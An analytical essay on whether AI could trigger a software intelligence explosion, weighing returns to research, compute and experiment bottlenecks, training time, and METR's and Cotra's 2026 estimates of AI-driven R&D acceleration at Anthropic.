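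Even if r is below 1, the initial speed-up could still produce a year of dramatic progress. If AI makes software progress eight times as fast and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress returns to its old pace after about seven doublings. Software would then be 128 times as efficient, in the time that two and a half doublings used to take, and AI might already be well above human level.

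Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that the company never gets more chips, which makes the explosion slower than it might be, and that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe or to understand how they work, which makes it faster. The weakest part is the ceiling, which they estimated by asking various people how much more efficient than human learning a machine could become. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of the two researchers accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

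### Harder ideas and sustained growth

The best-known evidence against the loop is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which showed that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer chips, farming and drug development takes much more research than it used to. For instance, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. AI developers have also used up easy gains that were available only once, such as discovering that they should delete duplicated text from the training data, or that their models were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

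However, r already accounts for this, as the chip figures show. Over roughly 40 years, research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That makes r for chips nearly 5, so if chips had been able to do their own research, progress would have accelerated sharply even though each improvement was harder to find than the last. The value would be lower if researchers had been unable to buy more equipment, because Bloom and colleagues measured research by total spending. Their finding shows that progress needs ever more effort, but not whether better AI would supply that effort quickly enough.

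The philosopher David Thorstad raises a broader objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that we have little reason to expect this because growth in most technologies runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess.

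Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and his point about sustained growth is a strong objection to that idea. Davidson and Houlden's main forecast requires less sustained growth, because ten doublings are enough for three years of progress. Software for recognising images and modelling language has already gone through more than ten doublings since 2012, although the numbers of researchers and chips were also growing.

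His point about linear gains is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs gained about 42 rating points a year over half a century. That is linear growth in the rating but exponential growth in the odds, which improved by about 27% a year against a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct. For the feedback loop, the useful scale is how much AI research a system can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

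### Naam's calculation

Naam expects AI to progress extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies, but calculates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that AI's growing contribution may only be offsetting the increasing difficulty of the research, which would explain why he sees no acceleration so far. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

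Naam's figure can be compatible with an r of 1.2 if people and computing power still account for most of AI research. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises total research effort by only 9%, or about an eighth of a doubling. With r at 1.2, that extra effort produces only 0.15 further doublings of software efficiency, so the feedback loop would need to be nearly seven times stronger to sustain itself. If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would double research effort. With the same r, that would produce 1.2 further doublings, and progress would accelerate.

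Naam and Davidson therefore make different assumptions about what happens as AI takes over the rest of the work. Davidson assumes that research effort will eventually grow in step with software. Naam estimates the strength of the feedback loop from what AI contributes now, and treats that estimate as a guide to what even fully autonomous AI could do.

Davidson's model also implies that the loop stays weak until AI can do nearly all the work, so today's weak loop is little evidence against him. Naam bases his figure on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues cite the same work and also conclude that AI's contribution is still below the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly the contribution will grow. Still, Naam is right that the fast view depends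 on something nobody has observed. No company has yet doubled its total research effort by doubling the efficiency of its software, and if some part of the work is hard to automate, perhaps none will be able to.

### The time each round takes

When r is above 1, the feedback model produces hyperbolic growth. In the example with a three-month first doubling, growth would reach infinity after about 10 months if r is 2 and after about 27 months if r is 1.2. Ord shows that this is partly an artefact of treating improvement as continuous, when in reality a company has to design, build and test an improved system before that system can start on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term from the study of nuclear chain reactions. Yudkowsky's chain-reaction example also showed how much a delay can matter.

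If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so software can't become infinitely good in that period, though it can still improve at an increasing rate. With r at 2, the tenth doubling in the example takes four days, which is plausible only if a company can complete a round of improvement that quickly. If every doubling took at least a month, the ten doublings would take about 14 months instead of 10. With r at 1.2, this minimum would make no difference, because each of the ten doublings already takes at least a month. A limit on generation time therefore matters most in the most extreme forecasts.

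Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off near some limit. Ord warns that this could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing accelerated after that, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

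He also explains why measurements may give little warning. Near the borderline between acceleration and slowdown, tiny differences in the returns lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI progress are rough. Returns can also change as AI improves. A company that measured an r of 1.1 this year would have some evidence that an explosion had begun, but r might rise or drop below 1 after a few more doublings.

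### Cheaper AI and better AI

The feedback model also simplifies by measuring software by its efficiency and assuming that twice the efficiency is worth twice the researchers. Ord points out that this describes an efficiency explosion, or "labour explosion", in which the same AI becomes cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards the model as a lower bound on what AI could achieve, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors smarter, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful.

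Tadepalli thinks the simplification can also make an explosion look too likely. In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can always replace one outstanding researcher, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much AI gets done, with a given amount of computing power, on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all.

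An intelligence explosion requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to take on new tasks. If AI becomes cheaper but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work and nothing can make up for a shortage of it. A company can move all its researchers onto that tenth, but research then goes at most ten times as fast, even if the AI is free. If AI takes on new tasks without becoming cheaper, the company has to spread the same computers over more kinds of work, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

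Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. The r for efficiency is the 1.07 already mentioned, and the r for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derived the capability figure from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and estimates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the AI research that people still have to do. This is a bold extrapolation, because research projects last for months and the estimate relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours.

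Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is more informative. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. It would therefore be most useful to measure how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. AI companies could probably measure this on their own models far better than outsiders can from published prices.

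Ord and Tadepalli consider different situations, which explains their apparent disagreement about whether greater efficiency is enough to sustain an explosion. Ord discusses models in which AI can already do research as well as people, so no human tasks remain to hold it back. In Tadepalli's model, the share of human tasks shrinks but never reaches zero. Greater efficiency could therefore be enough after full automation, but not before.

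Even if efficiency gains alone caused an explosion, the result would be an enormous number of human-level researchers, which is much less than superintelligence. Those researchers would still have to discover how to build AI that thinks better than they do. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would achieve this with current methods in fields that lack a clear way to score results. Tadepalli's model can't address the question, because it treats doing a task brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. AI that judged better than any person which research to pursue would count only as more efficient, although its judgement might speed up progress more than any number of extra human-level researchers. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow research down however cheap and capable the AI researchers become.

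## Whether computing power and experiments would hold research back

The main objection to premise 4 is that AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. They have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training a model, which takes chips. Suppose a company's machines can run 1,000 useful experiments a month. A thousand AI researchers might be enough to use all of that capacity, so a million would spend most of their time waiting. Tadepalli distinguishes the computing power used to run AI researchers, to train new models and to run experiments, and a company has to supply all three from the same data centres.

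### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both as multiples of today's level. In the constant-elasticity production function with equal weights,

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

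The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It can be roughly estimated from what companies buy. For example, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like lorries and drivers, and a shortage of one soon makes extra amounts of the other useless. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ is exactly 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, output is the square root of K × L.

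If computing power stays fixed at K = 1 and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and a thousand times as much labour produces 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.001), or just under twice as much research.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the objection is right, and a million researchers achieve barely more than a thousand would. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but at 0.9 that ceiling is 512 times today's level, which would leave room for a dramatic speed-up. The result also depends on the weights given to labour and computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a Cobb–Douglas formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing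 power 0.45. With those weights, a thousand times the labour yields 45 times the research, compared with 32 times under equal weights.

The elasticity, σ, also affects how high r, the returns to research, must be for progress to keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1) with equal weights, r has to exceed 2, because research grows at only half the rate of labour. None of the central estimates of r is that high, although Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already allows for scarce computing power. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to get easier as software improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could produce one without AI.

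### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of this elasticity for AI research. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

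The baseline version counts raw computing power. Its price fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The resulting elasticity is 2.58, so each doubling of wages relative to computing prices went with about six times as much computing power per employee.

Their alternative version counts "frontier experiments", the number of times a company's research computers could train a model as large as its biggest ones. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such training run rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if researchers need large experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

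In the equal-weights formula, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research by about 330 if the elasticity is 2.58, and adds nothing if it is zero. Both results come from the same data, but they rest on different assumptions about how much computing a useful experiment needs. Experiments became much cheaper over the decade if each needs a fixed number of calculations, but more expensive if each needs a fixed fraction of a frontier training run.

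Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant from year to year, so they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate counts raw computing power. If that were the right measure, allowing for the size of frontier models should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely. When they calculated computing prices in another way, the baseline elasticity fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters most.

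The record also doesn't cover the conditions of a software intelligence explosion. Computing power per employee rose enormously over the decade, but in such an explosion computing power per researcher would fall sharply, because AI labour would multiply while the supply of chips stayed the same. No AI company has ever experienced such a fall. An elasticity well above 1 and one well below it are both still plausible.

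### Getting more out of each experiment

Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully. If one idea in 20 works and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same chips yield four times as many discoveries. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But the success rate cannot exceed 100%, so better choices in this example could yield at most 20 times as many discoveries. After that, researchers could gain more from better judgement only by using it to find bigger ideas.

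Some improvements need hardly any experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. If a change only makes the same calculation run faster, researchers can check it on a few chips. It is unclear how many large gains of this kind remain.

Small-scale tests could save much more computing power. If a run a thousandth of the size of a frontier run predicts what would happen at full size, a company can do a thousand tests with the computing power of one frontier run. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their model and find that a fixed saving makes no difference to whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Learning to use runs a tenth as large, for example, would give a tenfold saving only once. Human researchers already rely on small tests, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating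 from them.

Extrapolation can also go wrong. In the best-known case, from 2020, Jared Kaplan (now Anthropic's chief science officer) and colleagues used small models to work out how developers should divide extra computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. Their rule was nearly right at the sizes they tested but increasingly wasteful at larger ones. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 in their work on the Chinchilla model. At the scale developers had reached by 2023, following the old rule would have taken almost four times as much computing power to get the same result.

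The weakest reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need. This is true of repeating last year's experiments, but better algorithms also improve the next frontier model. If researchers have to test ideas near that model's full size, each test takes up the same share of the company's chips as before. Chan and colleagues accept this point but think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in step with frontier models.

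### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Small tests are least reliable for ideas whose benefits grow with scale, and some of the most important ideas seem to be of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and of an older design called the LSTM, each with fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

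They then extrapolated to the much larger amounts of computing power that developers actually used. They estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold in 2017 and about 350-fold in 2023. This figure rises when developers buy more chips, even if nobody improves the Transformer. Together with the correction to Kaplan's rule, the Transformer accounts for 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, counted in doublings.

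Smaller inventions contributed little, and their benefits overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they tested in a small model, the compute needed fell by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. A large number of AI researchers finding many small improvements might therefore gain less than their individual results would suggest.

Scale dependence, where an idea helps more as computing power increases, causes two problems for a company with a fixed number of chips. A small-scale test can make a great idea look modest, so researchers might discard it. And later growth in computing power made the Transformer more valuable, but the company's inventions can't gain value that way.

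A good reply to the first problem comes from the same experiments. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using only small models, by training several sizes of each design and comparing how quickly they improved. AI researchers could test new ideas in the same way, though it would be harder for them because Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) addresses the second problem. Davidson agrees that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. Estimates of progress go badly wrong if they credit an old invention with many years of later growth in computing power. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each generation of algorithms with the one just before it, which leaves less time for computing power to grow.

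In his example, with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the newer model, so the 2026 algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ calculations. The 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, so the true efficiency gain at fixed scale would be 2.5-fold.

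This seemingly small correction could be decisive when r is close to 1. A 2.5-fold gain amounts to about a quarter fewer doublings than a 3.3-fold gain, which would lower r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. The real correction may be smaller or larger. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figures, which seems to require only modest extra work, mainly training their new algorithms at the previous year's scale.

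### Kaplan's statement on algorithms and chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan provided some evidence from inside a company, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

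Both statements can be true because a final training run is only one use of a company's chips. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments of 10²⁴ calculations each to find better algorithms, then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵. The experiments use 20 times as much computing power as the final run. Anyone comparing the new model with the old one would rightly attribute the improvement to algorithms, but the company could not have found those algorithms without the chips.

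In its report on the statement, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 also lists producing artificial training data and reinforcement learning as uses of computing power. Both matter more as ordinary data runs short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies already get around this with reinforcement learning, which requires more chips rather than more data.

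Kaplan's figures are evidence against the idea that algorithmic gains come mainly from ever larger training runs. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations used at most about five times as many as GPT-4 and are far more capable. But AI companies were also buying more chips for experiments over the same period, so the figures don't show that algorithms would have improved as quickly without the extra chips.

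Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress may speed up without much larger training runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This is plausible if AI researchers can fit their experiments onto the available chips, but whether they can is disputed.

People who expect an intelligence explosion also treat chips as a serious constraint. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their computing power from January 2027. In their example, a company starts with 64%, so the limit would cut that share by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year rather than prevent it.

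### The time it takes to train a model

Training takes time even when a company has enough chips. Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a run of that length, a company could complete at most four rounds of improvement a year. Making software a thousand times as efficient within the year would then require a 5.6-fold gain in each round. More researchers, human or AI, can't speed up a run that is already using all the chips.

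A company can use better algorithms to shorten training or to build a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both from the same gain. If training becomes eight times as efficient, the company can train the same model in 11 days instead of 90, or train a much better one for the full 90 days. It could also train for 45 days, which would give the new model four times the effective compute of the old one.

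Companies can avoid much of the wait by improving a model they already have. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference was larger between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which 机器之心 reports had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137.

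These gains still required chips and time for reinforcement learning, but they show that AI can become much better at a wide range of tasks without a new first stage of training. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far a company could improve a model this way before it had to start again with a new one.

A company can also train several models at once. Anthropic's data include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, each with a lower loss than the one before. If each came from a separate run, new models were finishing every month or two, so the runs must have been short or overlapping. Overlapping runs produce new models more often, but they don't speed up the feedback by as much, because the people and AI systems that designed November's model could use only the models that existed when its training began.

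Training takes too long for a company to plausibly produce many generations of models within weeks, but it might still make several years of progress in one year by training a few new models and improving each one frequently.

### Experiments on the value of experiments

Historical data can't easily separate the effects of labour and computing power, because AI companies increased both at once. This is one reason to run the experiments that Ho and Whitfill called for in an Epoch AI article. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

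Such a trial could take similar research teams, cut some teams' chips to a tenth, and measure how much longer those teams take to reach a goal, such as training a model to a fixed standard at half the usual cost. Cutting chips changes the balance of inputs in the same way as adding AI researchers, and is easier to arrange. With equal weights, the output of the teams with fewer chips would fall to 18% of normal if the elasticity is 0.5, 32% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2.

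A fairly small trial might distinguish the first of these results from the others, but telling 32% from 43% would take many more teams, because researchers differ so much in skill and luck. The difference matters because a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply research by 32 in one case and by 266 in the other. The elasticity might also change as chips became scarcer, so the most useful trials would include some very large cuts.

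A second kind of experiment would test how well small runs predict large ones. A company could let AI researchers develop improvements using only small models, have them forecast the benefit of each at full scale, and then train large models to check the forecasts. The experiment would be expensive, but companies already do part of this when they decide which ideas to include in a new model.

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on computing power as mixed, and they relied on Whitfill and Wu's analysis of historical data for the elasticity. They suggest that governments consider making AI companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. That month Anthropic began publishing its allocation of computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.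 Figures like these would replace the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, the assumption that research always uses a third as much computing power as training.

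## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies reveal little about how much of their research AI does or how much it speeds that research up. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an outside non-profit that tests what AI models can do, access to its internal data, which METR examined for eleven weeks. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most direct evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

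### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for models Anthropic had never released, and the date each became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can start helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

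Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result someone can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

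The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
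| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects the uncertainty.

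METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. Also, if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

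Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the index, for public models alone, could be read as one large jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April, with ordinary progress before and after. That reading is harder to defend once the unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

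### What caused the acceleration, and what readers can't check

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

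So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but it warned that much of the hidden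 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Readers can therefore use the benchmark scores to debate how large the acceleration was, but they can hardly check what caused it. That is a serious gap, because the feedback loop depends on the cause. If Anthropic sped up mainly by hiring people and finding a productive new training method, its progress could slow again once it had used up those gains, whereas if AI was responsible, better models should speed up progress further.

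METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Both the job offer and the risk of losing access are reasons to want a second group to see the same data, though neither suggests whether the estimate is too high or too low.

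### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety precautions to what the company's models can do, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it is plausible that AI caused the change, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

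Estimates of the acceleration crept towards that line during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | Well short of 2 |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not yet 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just under 2, and might exceed it |
| Late September | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
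| November | METR's assessment | About 2 |
| November | Anthropic's filing to sell shares | May "imminently" meet the threshold |

The public version of the August report sounded more definite than the private one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public position as being that research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate, a factor of just under 2, was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

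METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report, in February, when Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff to argue that the risk was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument, because the survey was small, badly framed and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

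Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from a doubling in the rate of progress, but the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was slow for part of that period, the recent rate could be twice the average and still fall short of the threshold.

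### Why a doubling implies a much larger uplift

Acceleration is how much faster overall AI progress has become, while uplift is how much more each human researcher gets done with AI. Uplift has to be much larger than acceleration, because progress doesn't depend only on researchers' labour. Cotra calculates how much larger in three steps.

She begins with effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let c be the number of doublings a year that used to come from training compute, and a the number that came from algorithms. To double the pace of progress, algorithms must improve

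2 + c ÷ a

times as fast as before. If the two used to contribute equally, that is 3 times. If training compute contributed half as much as algorithms, it is 2.5 times. Cotra puts the figure at roughly 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3, because the acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks and AI may not have caused all of it. This step assumes that the benchmark index rises by equal amounts each time effective compute doubles.

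The second step is to estimate how much more labour a given speed-up in algorithmic progress requires. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important and combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. If that computing power grows only at its old rate, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, it would take about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

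The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power kept up with the rising difficulty of research. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, but the company can't hire twice as fast, so AI has to make up a growing difference. Suppose each year of progress at the old pace doubled the labour that research needed. After a year at double the pace, the company would face an extra year's worth of difficulty, and an uplift that began at 5 would have to reach 10 to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift is about 10 today and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

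Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers having ten days for each day that passes outside, not to having ten times as many researchers. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate.

It is less impressive because her result depends so much on the starting figure. The table shows her first two steps applied to other accelerations that METR considers possible. The lower figure in each range assumes that training compute previously contributed nothing, and the higher figure assumes that it contributed as much as algorithms.

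| Acceleration | How much faster algorithms must improve | Uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 1.7 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 2.0 to 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2 to 3 times | 4 to 9 times |
| 3 | 3 to 5 times | 9 to 25 times |

An uplift of 12 is compatible with an acceleration of 2, but an uplift of 2 would be compatible with an acceleration of 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising. Kaplan's figures for the year's Claude models also suggest that training compute has contributed little at Anthropic recently, which makes the lower end of each range more likely.

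### Whether Anthropic also used more chips for research

Cotra's second step assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli disputes this because METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power used for training. If AI lets researchers try many more ideas, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, and a sensible company would move more of its chips to research.

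Suppose that AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company gives them K times the computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. Counted in doublings, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from chips. Applied to the 80% that METR credits to AI, that split leaves 44% for AI itself and 36% for the additional chips. The argument assumes that a company can obtain much more research computing without paying a higher price for it. That seems doubtful when its customers want the same chips, and if the price rises, the company will buy less and AI will deserve more of the credit.

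METR may have credited AI with the effect of the chips too, since Anthropic would have had less use for them without AI. The split between AI and chips still matters, because if chips caused much of the progress, limiting research computing would slow it. The split also changes Cotra's answer, because if labour and computing power rose together, algorithms could improve 2 to 3 times as fast with an uplift of only 2 to 3, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

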